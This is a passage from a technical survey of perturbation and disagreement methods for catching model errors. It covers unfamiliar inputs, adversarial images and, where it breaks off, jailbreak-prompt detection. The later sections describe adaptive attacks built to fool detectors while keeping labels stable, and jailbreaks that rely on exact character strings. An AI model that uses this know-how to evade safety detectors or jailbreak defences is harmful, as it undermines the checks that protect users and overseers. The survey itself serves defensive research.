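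In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use a wider set of related questions to measure how stable a model's correct answers are. They began with 995 questions that Qwen3 30B answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they added misleading context, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 33.8%. Answers were more resistant when the model also did well on related facts. In one comparison, accuracy fell by 17.6 points where the model did best on related facts and by 28.8 points where it did worst.

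An operator can't use this method directly to find errors, because Xu and colleagues wrote the related questions from the known right answer. The operator could write them from the model's answer instead, but the model may answer many of them correctly even when its original answer is false. For example, a model that wrongly names Rosa Parks may correctly describe her life and her 1955 protest. Asking about Claudette Colvin might expose the mistake, but the operator would have to know that she is relevant.

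### Asking a different model

A second model may not have learned the same falsehood. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B repeated the same wrong answer in every sample.

Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025), in *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, collected about 40 answers per question in total from a team of several models and calculated semantic entropy over all the answers. They tested 586 teams of strong, evenly matched models on 11 sets of questions. On average, a team's AUROC was 5.6% higher than that of its median member answering alone with the same number of samples, and 1.8% higher than that of its best member.

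Tan and colleagues show one model's answer to a second model, train a probe on the second model's internal signals, and combine its score with the score from a probe on the first model. On repeated errors, this raised the AUROC from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. Much of the gain may come from the second model being better rather than from its being different. Qwen2.5 7B's own probe scored 0.825. When Llama 3.1 70B checked Qwen's answers, Llama's probe scored 0.874 alone and 0.879 combined with Qwen's. Using a Llama model with 3 billion parameters instead raised the score only to 0.845.

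However, different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that this is more common among accurate models and models from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of questions at least one model was right. The 87% figure is much higher than the 9.6% in Tan and colleagues' test, partly because it counts only models that answered incorrectly and because multiple-choice questions have few wrong options.

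Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the models accept 10% and 5% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept 0.5%. Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.26 for probes on models from different families, which would raise that share to 2.2%, and 0.36 for probes on models within a family, which would raise it to 2.9%.

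Choosing a second model from another family therefore helps only a little, and the benefit can disappear if that model is less accurate. In the experiments, both models in a pair accepted 8.9% of false claims when they came from different families, compared with 9.8% when they came from the same family. With another type of probe, the rates were 8.9% for different families and 8.4% for the same family.

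Some errors remain even when several models answer the same question. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found six of 198 science problems on which every model gave the same answer and that answer was wrong according to the marking scheme. Two of these were not genuine shared errors. In the other four, the models made the same assumption, such as that an enthalpy should be reported per mole.

### Checking outside sources

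Outside evidence can contradict a false belief that every model shares, but only if the evidence covers the question. MiniCheck scored 0.987 on ScientistQA when given full profiles of the scientists, which contain the facts needed to choose between them. On arithmetic and reading questions, it scored no higher than 0.604.

Finding an error also doesn't ensure that outside knowledge will correct it. In tests by Kim and colleagues, three methods that supply such knowledge corrected only about 20% of the persistent errors they flagged, though methods without it corrected almost none. Kim and colleagues suggest checking whether the added text contains the fact the model lacks.

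The passages a search retrieves can depend on how the question is worded. When Ganesh and colleagues added Wikipedia passages to the prompts, more answers became right and stable, but some consistent errors became unstable. In one case, Llama 3 8B Instruct usually gave 1992 as the year a bar owner retired. Only some paraphrases retrieved the passage with the correct year, 1989, and self-consistency fell from 0.82 to 0.45. Ganesh and colleagues treat this instability as a drawback, but it would also let a disagreement alarm catch an error it had missed before. An operator who combines retrieval with rewording should therefore run a new search for each version of the question.

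## Unfamiliar inputs in images and text

A model may also give a stable wrong answer because the input is unlike anything in its training data (out-of-distribution). Disagreement can flag such inputs only if the model's answers are less stable on them than on familiar inputs.

### Why unfamiliar inputs may or may not be unstable

One reason to expect perturbations to affect familiar and unfamiliar images differently is that training can reward confident, stable answers only on the familiar ones. *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) expresses this as a bound for networks trained to resist small adversarial changes. The loss is −ln of the probability the network gives the right class. If the average loss under the worst small change is below E, the average confidence under that change stays above e⁻ᴱ, assuming the network's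 top class is the right one. For E = 0.2, this lower bound is about 82%.

The bound applies only to familiar images, so it doesn't show that confidence will fall on unfamiliar ones. The inequality Kalita and Singh proved for label flips shows how an unfamiliar image can get a stable label. Suppose a cat-and-dog network has learned to associate pointed ears with cats, and receives a drawing full of sharp triangles. If the raw scores are 12 for cat and 2 for dog, the margin is 10, and a perturbation must shift the scores by at least 10/√2, or about 7.1, to change the label. Strong but irrelevant evidence can therefore produce a meaningless label that is stable and has high confidence.

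*ValUES* found that disagreement across views detected the shift from video-game images to images of real cities very well, but detected an unfamiliar type of lung nodule only slightly better than chance.

### Disagreement across random views

Kalita and Singh tested their consistency score on their 14 natively trained CIFAR-10 networks. The unfamiliar images were 1,000 photographs of street numbers from the SVHN dataset and 1,000 images from CIFAR-100, which has the same format as CIFAR-10 but different classes.

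They compared the score with plain confidence and two other scores that need only one run of the model. The energy score is based on ln Σ eᶻ, where z runs over the raw class scores, so it indicates an unfamiliar image when no class has a high raw score. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the model's internal features for an image lie from the average for the nearest class, allowing for how much the features normally vary in each direction.

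| Score | Runs per image | AUROC, street numbers | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 1 | 0.890 | 0.853 |
| Energy | 1 | 0.889 | 0.853 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1 | 0.889 | 0.801 |
| Consistency, all six changes | 7 | 0.841 | 0.844 |
| Consistency, added noise only | 2 | 0.910 | 0.846 |
| Label stability, all six changes | 7 | 0.684 | 0.725 |

Kalita and Singh correctly predicted that consistency would not beat the energy score or the Mahalanobis distance on street numbers, or plain confidence on CIFAR-100. They did not predict that consistency under noise would beat plain confidence on street numbers, as it did in 39 of 42 runs. Noise was one of six perturbations tested and gave no advantage on CIFAR-100, so the result needs confirming on other collections before an operator relies on it.

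*TTA-OOD*, a 2024 study of gastrointestinal images, looks for differences in how a network trained on healthy images responds to randomly altered copies of healthy and unfamiliar ones. *Steerable Equivariant Representation Learning* (2023) averages a network's raw scores over random views and uses the resulting confidence to distinguish ordinary photographs from corrupted ones. A network whose features change predictably under augmentation did better than one trained to ignore augmentation on 12 of 15 kinds of corruption. This suggests that training a network to ignore a change can make that change less useful for detecting unfamiliar images.

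### A directed nudge to the image

ODIN makes one calculated change to an image instead of several random ones. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, introduced the method, which has three steps:

1. **Temperature.** Divide the raw scores by a large number T, such as 1,000, before applying softmax.
2. **Nudge.** Change every pixel by a tiny amount ε in the direction that raises confidence in the predicted class.
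3. **Threshold.** Run the network on the new image and flag it if the confidence is still low.

The first step changes what the confidence measures without altering the image. Suppose a photograph of a dog has raw scores of 8 for dog, 7 for cat and 0 for each of eight other classes, while an unfamiliar image has one score of 5 and nine of 1.5. Ordinary softmax gives the dog photograph a confidence of 73% and the unfamiliar image 79%, because the photograph's cat score is close to its dog score. With a very high temperature, the ranking depends almost entirely on the average gap between the top score and the rest. That gap is 7.2 for the dog photograph and 3.5 for the unfamiliar image, so the dog photograph now ranks as more familiar.

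The effect of the nudge depends on the gradient, which measures how sensitive the confidence S is to each pixel:

ln S(nudged image) ≈ ln S(original image) + ε × (sum of the absolute gradients of ln S)

Suppose a familiar image and an unfamiliar one both have a confidence of 0.70, and ε is 0.001. If the gradients add up to 240 for the familiar image and 60 for the unfamiliar one, the nudge raises their confidence to about 0.89 and 0.74. Liang and colleagues found that familiar images tended to have larger gradients than unfamiliar images with the same confidence.

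They trained a network on CIFAR-10 and set each method's threshold to accept 95% of the CIFAR-10 test images. Plain confidence also accepted 34.7% of cropped photographs from TinyImageNet, while ODIN accepted only 4.3%. The gain almost disappeared on a harder test, in which they trained a network on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and used images from the other 20 as unfamiliar inputs. Plain confidence accepted 84.1% of these images and ODIN 81.1%.

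According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the temperature usually improves detection more than the nudge does. Liang and colleagues used 1,000 images from each unfamiliar collection to choose T and ε for that collection, but an operator rarely knows what unfamiliar inputs will arrive. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) introduced a way to choose ε without unfamiliar examples.

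ODIN has since done worse than plain confidence in many tests. On networks trained on CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.863 for ODIN and 0.898 for plain confidence across six collections of unfamiliar images. They explain that ODIN's nudge raises confidence on unfamiliar images that resemble the training data, while confidence on familiar images is already too high to rise much.

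PRO, the method from Chen and colleagues, nudges the image in the opposite direction. It lowers the confidence in several small steps and uses the lowest value found. Chen and colleagues observed that confidence falls further on unfamiliar images, while Liang and colleagues found larger gradients on familiar ones. Both can be true because Liang and colleagues compared images with equal confidence, whereas Chen and colleagues compared averages. Familiar images usually start with larger margins, where the same shift in raw scores changes the probability less. In a two-class example, reducing a margin of 8 to 6 lowers the confidence from 99.97% to 99.75%, while reducing a margin of 2 to 0 lowers it from 88% to 50%. That difference alone cannot improve detection, since the two images keep the same order. PRO helps only if some unfamiliar images start with higher confidence than some familiar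 ones and end with lower confidence.

PRO improved detection on small networks, especially one trained to withstand corrupted images. Its advantage shrank on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, because the perturbation also lowered confidence on familiar images.

### Recognising the transformation

Another approach trains a network to identify the change made to an image. Izhak Golan and Ran El-Yaniv proposed this for anomaly detection in 2018. In a simple version, engineers rotate each familiar image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and train a network to identify the angle. To test a new image, they rotate it by each of the four angles and average the probabilities the network gives to the correct ones. A familiar photograph of a cat might score 0.95, while an unfamiliar image on which the network does no better than chance would score about 0.25.

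Rotation prediction differs from measuring disagreement because the right answer changes with the view, and the operator knows it for each one. A network that confidently names the same angle for all four copies is wrong on three of them, so the method detects the failure even though the answers are stable. However, the score measures how well the network recognises rotation, which is only indirectly related to familiarity. A network trained on cats may correctly identify a dog's rotation because both animals have their legs at the bottom. The method would also fail on familiar objects that look the same at every angle, such as blood cells. It requires extra training, so it can't work with a commercial model that returns only labels.

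### Detectors that leave the image unchanged

Many of the best current detectors need no perturbation. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) used the features of DINOv3, a large pretrained image model, to calculate a version of the Mahalanobis distance that needs no class labels. The table compares this distance with methods that Chen and colleagues tested, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar collection. Nearest-neighbour distance measures how far an image's features are from those of training images. The PRO results use GEN, a confidence score based on several class probabilities.

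| Detector and network | Changes the image | AUROC, street numbers | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN, ResNet-18 | Yes | 0.846 | 0.822 |
| Plain confidence, ResNet-18 | No | 0.915 | 0.872 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance, ResNet-18 | No | 0.927 | 0.897 |
| PRO, ResNet-18 | Yes | 0.944 | 0.895 |
| PRO, corruption-resistant network | Yes | 0.969 | 0.919 |
| Mahalanobis distance, DINOv3 | No | 0.983 | 0.970 |

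The table compares methods that use different networks, so it doesn't show that distance is always better than perturbation. DINOv3's training data probably included many objects of the kinds in CIFAR-100, so they are unfamiliar only relative to the task. Still, for an operator who can choose any detector, one run of a strong pretrained model is hard to outperform. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) also uses a pretrained model, the image-and-text model CLIP, to compare images with written descriptions, and scored 0.918 on CIFAR-100.

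Detection is harder with more classes. Barkley and colleagues' best AUROCs were 0.865 and 0.910 on two collections chosen to resemble the 200 ImageNet classes they used. No method is best in every setting. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 detection scores, all calculated without altering the image. For convolutional networks, those based on the raw class scores did best on unfamiliar images close to the training data, and those based on the geometry of the features did better on images further from it. Different detection scores did best for transformers.

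Reported results can also be too high if engineers tune a detector on the collection used to test it. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, fitted detectors to unfamiliar images and tested them on other images from the same collection, then repeated the test with that whole collection held out of the fitting. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, the AUROC of a linear detector that used internal features fell from 0.945 to 0.747, because the detector had mostly learned to recognise particular collections. A score that requires no fitting reached 0.808 in both cases.

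The inflation was smaller for simple detectors. Choosing a single constant on the test collection raised the AUROC by about 0.015, while choosing it on a separate validation collection caused no inflation. In ODIN's original tests, both settings were chosen using images from the test collection, so its early results may be somewhat too high.

### What counts as unfamiliar to a language model

For a classifier with ten classes, an image that fits none of them is unfamiliar. The boundary is less clear for a language model trained on much of the web, and an input can be unfamiliar in several ways.

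| What is unfamiliar | Example | What rewording might show |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | The rules of one village's annual festival | Guesses may vary, but the model may repeat the rules of a better-known festival |
| Language | A question in a language with little text online | Answers may vary because the paraphrasing model makes mistakes too |
| Format | A machine log, or a message full of typing errors | A rewording may turn the text into a familiar format and hide the problem |
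| Date | "Who is the mayor?", after an election later than the training data | The model may name the previous mayor every time |
| No answer | "In which year did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize?" (she won two) | Invented years may vary, but a correct objection should remain stable |

An unfamiliar input doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. A model may correctly translate a new sentence or label a question as unanswerable. It can also be wrong about a familiar topic, as the Rosa Parks example shows. An operator therefore has to decide whether the detector should detect unfamiliar inputs or wrong answers.

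Character noise is also a problem because it can make a familiar text unfamiliar. *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) uses character and word edits to create unfamiliar test texts for detectors of machine writing. If an operator adds typing errors to an ordinary question and the answer changes, the errors themselves may have caused the change.

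### Evidence from text

Few studies seem to have tested perturbation directly on unfamiliar text. *Perturb-and-Compare Approach for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples in Constrained Access Environments* (2024) does so with a method called MixDiff, which applies the same change to a new input and to a similar familiar one, then compares how much the classifier's outputs move. For text, the change is to join another text to each input. The familiar input serves as a control that ordinary disagreement lacks, because a change that disturbs every input will also disturb the familiar one.

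The test used four sets of requests to digital assistants. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on 25%, 50% or 75% of the request types and treated the rest as unfamiliar. MixDiff consistently improved the existing scores they added it to. But joining two requests changes the meaning, so the result doesn't show that paraphrasing or masking would work. It also doesn't show how a language model would behave when writing free text, because the test used a classifier with a fixed list of request types.

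Embedding distance has stronger evidence for this kind of task. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (2019) introduced CLINC150, a set of assistant requests that includes some outside the assistant's scope, and found that every method it tried struggled to identify those. Barkley and colleagues have since reached an AUROC of 0.903 on CLINC150 with the Mahalanobis distance and features from Qwen3-4B, compared with 0.791 for BERT. With film reviews as the familiar texts and other collections as the unfamiliar ones, Qwen3-4B scored 0.951 and BERT 0.965. The language model calculates these features as it reads the prompt, so the operator can reject an input before the model writes anything. A second detector from the same study added about 5 milliseconds.

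Another option that needs no altered inputs is likelihood, the probability a model assigns to the text. *GAPX* (2022) uses a related measure, perplexity, to decide how much weight to give one part of a system that recognises paraphrases. But unfamiliar inputs can have a higher likelihood than familiar ones. Barkley and colleagues cite an image model whose likelihood separated CIFAR-10 from street numbers with an AUROC of 0.091, which means the unfamiliar street numbers usually had the higher likelihood. Short, simple sentences on a new topic could cause the same problem in text.

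Rewording is most useful where likelihood and embedding distance are both weak. A question about last week's election can look almost identical to one about an election ten years ago, so its likelihood and embedding may not show that the model lacks the answer. If the model guesses, its answers may change when the question is reworded. Embedding distance also requires a collection of familiar examples, which is easy to assemble for a banking assistant but not for a general chatbot.

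### What a fair test would need

A test of whether rewording can detect unfamiliar text should report results for each kind of unfamiliarity separately, since a detector might catch questions with no answer but miss outdated facts. The familiar and unfamiliar inputs should have similar lengths and styles, or the detector could succeed by recognising length or style instead of unfamiliarity. For questions about recent events, researchers need a model with a known training cutoff and no access to web search.

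The test should measure unfamiliarity and error separately. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compare unfamiliar images only with familiar ones that the network classified correctly, so flagging ordinary mistakes does not improve a detector's score. A text study could do the same and also report how often the model answers the unfamiliar questions correctly.

Studies should compare rewording with likelihood, embedding distance and output sampling as ways to detect unfamiliar inputs. *Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs* (2026) compares how altered inputs and repeated sampling affect accuracy, using the same number of model calls for each. A detection study should also match the number of calls, including those that write the rewordings. People would need to check the rewordings for each kind of input, because a paraphrasing model may make more mistakes in a rare language or on a new topic. Researchers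 should set any detection threshold on datasets that they don't use in the final test.

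## Adversarial images

Kalita and Singh's tests on noisy images showed that disagreement can help when something has distorted a model's raw scores. An attacker who crafts an adversarial image distorts those scores on purpose, usually with changes too faint for a person to notice.

### Why a crafted image can give itself away

An adversarial attack combines many tiny effects. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, three for each pixel. Suppose a classifier scores "cat" 2 points above "fox", and an attacker nudges every number in the direction that favours "fox", with each nudge shifting the margin by 0.001. Together the nudges shift it by about 3.1, so "fox" now leads by about 1.1. If someone then rotates the image slightly, the nudges no longer line up with the network's sensitivities. In the simplest case, half now favour "cat" and half favour "fox", so they cancel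 and the label returns to "cat". Blurring and compression weaken the pattern by removing fine detail. The cat's outline covers hundreds of pixels and survives all three changes.

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, measured how often transforming an attacked image restores the correct label. They attacked a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet with four methods, which fooled it on most images. Averaging the predictions over 30 random crops gave the right label for 40% to 60% of the attacked images. Without the defence, the network labelled 76% of unaltered images correctly. The attacker knew the network but not the defence.

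Some adversarial images withstand perturbation better than others. The attacks in *RAID* (2025) targeted classifiers that recognise AI-generated pictures and could change each pixel value by up to 16 levels out of 255. A random horizontal flip changed their success rate by at most 7.9 percentage points, even though they were not designed to survive flipping.

### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, turned this fragility into a detector with four steps:

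1. **Simplify.** Make copies of the image with less detail. One copy has fewer colours. Another has each pixel replaced by the median of its neighbours, which removes isolated specks. A third averages similar patches from different parts of the image.
2. **Compare.** Run the classifier on the original and on each copy. For each copy, add up the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities. The total lies between 0 and 2.
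3. **Combine.** Keep the largest total, since different attacks are sensitive to different simplifications.
4. **Apply a threshold.** Raise an alarm if the total is above a value that at most 5% of a sample of ordinary images exceed.

Suppose the classifier gives an image 90% for "fox" and 10% for "cat", but gives the smoothed copy 20% and 80%. Each probability changes by 0.7, so the total change is 1.4.

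The table shows how well the best combination of simplifications detected images that had fooled the classifier. The tests used up to eleven attacks, none of which was designed to evade the detector.

| Images | Threshold | Attacked images detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.003 | 98% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.14 | 85% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet | 1.21 | 86% | 8.3% |

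The threshold for digits is tiny because turning every pixel black or white barely changes a digit. Doing so also removes many attacks, since a dark pixel that an attacker brightens from 0.1 to 0.4 still turns black. Simplifying photographs does more damage. On CIFAR-10, median smoothing restored the correct label for 77% of attacked images but lowered accuracy on ordinary ones from 94.8% to 89.3%. That loss is a reason to use the smoothed copy only for comparison and keep the model's label for the original image.

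The detection rates are somewhat optimistic because Xu and colleagues chose each combination based on its results against the same attacks. The averages also include some low rates. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught only 21% and 55% of the images from two simple early attacks, possibly because those attacks change the pixels more than squeezing can undo.

### Comparing an image with one transformed copy

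A simpler test transforms the image once and checks whether the network's confidence in the original label changes. *Metamorphic Detection of Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning Models With Affine Transformations* (Mekala, Magnusson and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an attacked image that a network labelled "submarine" with about 73% confidence. Rotating the image by half a degree reduced that confidence to about 13% and changed the label to "carrier ship". On average, this rotation changed the confidence by 33 percentage points for attacked images and 0.5 points for clean ones.

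A single comparison missed too many attacks, so the detector applied each transformation at 60 strengths and raised an alarm if any change in confidence was unusually large.

| Transformation | Attacked images detected | Clean images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 79.3% | 97% |
| Shear (slanting the image) | 90% | 100% |
| Scaling | 85.3% | 100% |
| Shift | 93.7% | 100% |

The network had trained on randomly transformed images, which probably helped here by keeping clean predictions steady, though such training can make disagreement useless for finding ordinary errors. The perfect scores on clean images are surprising because the alarm limit for a one-degree shear works out at about 5.6 points, yet the confidence of at least one clean image in the sample used to set the limits moved by 27 points. Mekala and colleagues also tested only one simple attack.

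These results from 2017 to 2019 are now mainly of historical interest, since they show what worked against attackers who ignored the defence. Even against such attackers, no single transformation is reliable. *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Effect of Image Transformation in Adversarial Detection* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) compared nine transformations on ImageNet photographs. Reducing the colour depth to 4 bits caught every image from one attack but only 9% from another, and wrongly flagged 33% of clean images. The best single transformation had an AUROC of 0.90. A small network that combined all nine reached 0.97, but it was trained on examples of the same three attacks used to test it.

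Adversarial images can still be fragile when they target newer models. *GapAttack* (2026) reports that images crafted against ImageBind, a model that handles several kinds of data, were less stable under transformation than clean images when the attack did not account for the transformations.

### Consistency when the attacker ignores the detector

Before running their attack experiment, Kalita and Singh predicted that consistency would beat confidence. They attacked their 14 natively trained CIFAR-10 networks using 500 test images per run, changing each pixel value by at most 2, 4 or 8 levels out of 255. The table gives the AUROC for telling attacked images from clean ones.

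| Score | Runs per image | 2 levels | 4 levels | 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 1 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Label stability | 7 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Consistency score | 7 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Movement of internal features | 7 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The prediction held in all 42 runs at every strength. The AUROC for confidence falls below 0.5 because the attack makes the network assign higher confidence to the wrong label than it usually assigns to a right one. An operator could reverse the score and treat very high confidence as suspicious, which would give an AUROC of 0.98 at 8 levels. But this would also flag the clean images that the network classifies with the highest confidence, and an attacker doesn't have to push confidence that high.

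Consistency becomes a worse detector as the attack gets stronger, probably because a stronger attack gives the wrong label a larger margin, which mild changes can't overcome. The network's internal features can move even when the label doesn't, which may explain why their movement under the same six changes was the best signal. The choice of change also matters. With added noise alone, the consistency score reached just 0.58 at 2 levels and 0.06 at 8.

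### When the attacker knows the detector

An adaptive attacker knows the detector and designs the attack to evade it. Kalita and Singh simulated such an attacker on four of the networks. The attack was designed to alter the label and keep the new label stable under the six changes. A weight set how much stability counted.

| Pixel limit | Weight on stability | Attacks that changed the label | AUROC, attacked vs. clean images | AUROC, wrong vs. right labels among attacked images |
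|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 levels | None | 98% | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 4 levels | Middle | 70% | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| 4 levels | Highest | 6% | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| 8 levels | None | 100% | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 8 levels | Middle | 86% | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| 8 levels | Highest | 9% | 0.05 | 0.82 |

At the middle weight, the attacker still fooled the networks on most images, and detection became much weaker. At the highest weight, detection failed completely, but so did more than 90% of the attacks. Images produced by this attack rarely fooled the network while also staying stable.

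The AUROCs of 0.09 and 0.05 understate the detector's performance because they count every attacked image, including the large majority that kept their original label. Accepting those images does an operator little harm. The last column shows that consistency still separated wrong labels from right ones among the attacked images. The share of attacks that both change the label and trigger no alarm would be a more useful figure. Kalita and Singh don't report it, but at the highest weight it can't be more than 6% or 9%.

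They tried only one form of adaptive attack, with three weights and 20 adjustment steps. They warn that stronger or differently weighted attacks may break the trade-off, and they do not claim that the method is robust.

Other evidence suggests the warning is justified. *TriScore* (2026) combines agreement between an image and its flipped and cropped copies with two other signals. Its adaptive test used the most effective weight for each network and limited pixel changes to 4 levels. The attack fooled the classifiers on at least 99.7% of images, and between 85% and 99% of attacks escaped a detector set to a 5% false alarm rate. The detector and networks differ from Kalita and Singh's, so the results don't contradict each other, but the *TriScore* results show that attackers can sometimes fool a model while still looking stable.

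### Adaptive tests as the standard

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten published detectors and showed that attackers who knew how the detectors worked could evade all of them. They recommend testing a detector against attackers who don't know it exists, attackers who know its type, and attackers who know every detail. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) still describes detectors of this kind, including feature squeezing, as heuristics that adaptive attackers routinely bypass.

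Results for feature squeezing depend heavily on the details of the adaptive test. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reported that attackers who knew about the method could evade it. Xu and colleagues ran that attack against a stricter version of their detector for handwritten digits. With no limit on pixel changes, the attack succeeded on 68% of images, though many of the altered images no longer looked like digits. When they trimmed the changes to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the success rate fell to 1%. But trimming an attack afterwards is a weaker test than searching within the limit from the start.

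Randomly varying the cutoff between black and white, so that the attacker couldn't know it exactly, lowered the attack's success rate without a pixel limit from 68% to 17%. An attacker who prepared for three different cutoffs raised it to 47%.

Adaptive tests can contain mistakes too. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) gives a network several resolutions of an image at once. It combines this with two other kinds of ensemble and reports about 70% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. An outside evaluation, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), challenged the method. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks* (2025) replied that the near-zero accuracy first reported came from pixel changes up to 20 times the permitted size, but concedes that attacks within the limit have some success.

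### Certified smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids this contest between attacks and defences by proving that no attack below a certain size can change the label. The method is an input perturbation ensemble that adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the best possible guarantee for one common kind of noise.

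The guarantee depends on how clearly the leading label wins. If its share of the vote is at least p₁ and no other label's share exceeds p₂, the label can't change under any alteration smaller than

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If σ is 0.5 and the shares are 90% and 10%, then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, which are on a scale from 0 to 1.

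On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues built a classifier that was both correct and certified against alterations smaller than 0.5 for 49% of test images. A 224-by-224-pixel colour image contains 150,528 numbers, so an alteration of size 0.5 spread evenly would change each number by a third of a brightness level. An alteration that changed every number by 2 levels would have a size of about 3, six times the limit.

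The guarantee holds within the limit whatever the attacker knows, but it covers only the label that wins the vote, not the original network's label. A certificate also has a small chance of being wrong, because the vote shares are estimated from a finite sample. Everyday changes can fall far outside the limit. Rotating Kalita and Singh's STL-10 photographs by 2 degrees altered them by an average of 39 on the same scale.

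A certified label can still be wrong, as with the no-flip certificate. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures the strength of an attack on a smoothed classifier by the size of the region around the crafted image that is certified for the wrong label.

More noise can widen the guarantee, but it also hides image detail. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) cites several studies that found an inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) names the time needed for prediction and certification as the main weakness of randomized smoothing. Researchers have since adapted smoothing to text prompts.

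### Rewording the question about an image

A vision-language model takes an image and a question about it, so a defender can vary the question and leave the image alone. An image crafted to make the model answer one question wrongly may not affect its answers to others. In *PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026), a language model writes five rewordings of the question and splits each into three simpler questions, such as which garment is most prominent. The vision-language model answers all 15. The language model then combines each group of three answers into one, and the five results go to a vote.

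The table shows the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model, on attacked images. The attack can change each pixel by at most 2 levels. ImageNet-D tests object recognition, and VQA-v2 tests whether a model can answer questions about photographs.

| Defence | ImageNet-D | VQA-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Ten paraphrases and a vote | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| JPEG compression | 0.51 | 0.68 |
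| Random changes to the image | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| PDA | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| PDA and random changes to the image | 0.67 | 0.80 |

Ordinary paraphrasing had almost no effect, so most of PDA's benefit on these tests seems to come from splitting the question. A lighter version without splitting also reached 0.57 on ImageNet-D, but it changed the wording more than a paraphrase would, for example by replacing the options "t-shirt" and "jeans" with "upper wear" and "lower wear". Simple changes to the image worked nearly as well as PDA, and combining the two worked best.

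PDA also raised accuracy on clean ImageNet-D images, from 0.63 to 0.76, so part of its gain on adversarial images comes from simpler questions helping the model in general. On images crafted against LLaVA, PDA raised GPT-5's accuracy from 0.67 to 0.76 on ImageNet-D and from 0.81 to 0.90 on VQA-v2, with similar gains for Claude and Gemini. Without these commercial models' scores on clean images, it isn't clear how much of their gain came from undoing the attack.

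PDA lost little accuracy against attacks that accounted for its random rewordings and splits, scoring between 0.53 and 0.55 on ImageNet-D and between 0.70 and 0.74 on VQA-v2. However, these attacks may have been too weak to test PDA properly. On VQA-v2, the attack that accounted for both rewording and splitting did less damage than those that accounted for only one, although a well-tuned attack with more information should do at least as much.

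On ImageNet-D with a larger LLaVA model, the full method took 15.5 seconds per image and the lighter version took 5.5 seconds, compared with 4.5 seconds without a defence. PDA uses the vote to correct the answer and doesn't raise an alarm. An operator could also treat a split vote as a warning, but the experiments don't test how well that would distinguish attacked images from clean ones.

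## Jailbreak prompts

Some jailbreak prompts depend on an exact string of characters. A few random edits can break such an attack while leaving an ordinary request readable. A detector gives the model several altered copies of a prompt and flags the prompt if the answers differ. A smoothing defence instead takes a vote among the answers and returns one from the majority, so the attack can fail even if it is not detected.

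### Detecting attacks from diverging answers

*JAILGUARD* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector with 18 ways of altering an input, eight for text and ten for images.

| Input | What changes | Alterations |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Characters | Random replacement, insertion or deletion; added punctuation |
| Text | Words | Synonyms |
| Text | The whole text | Translation into a random language and back |
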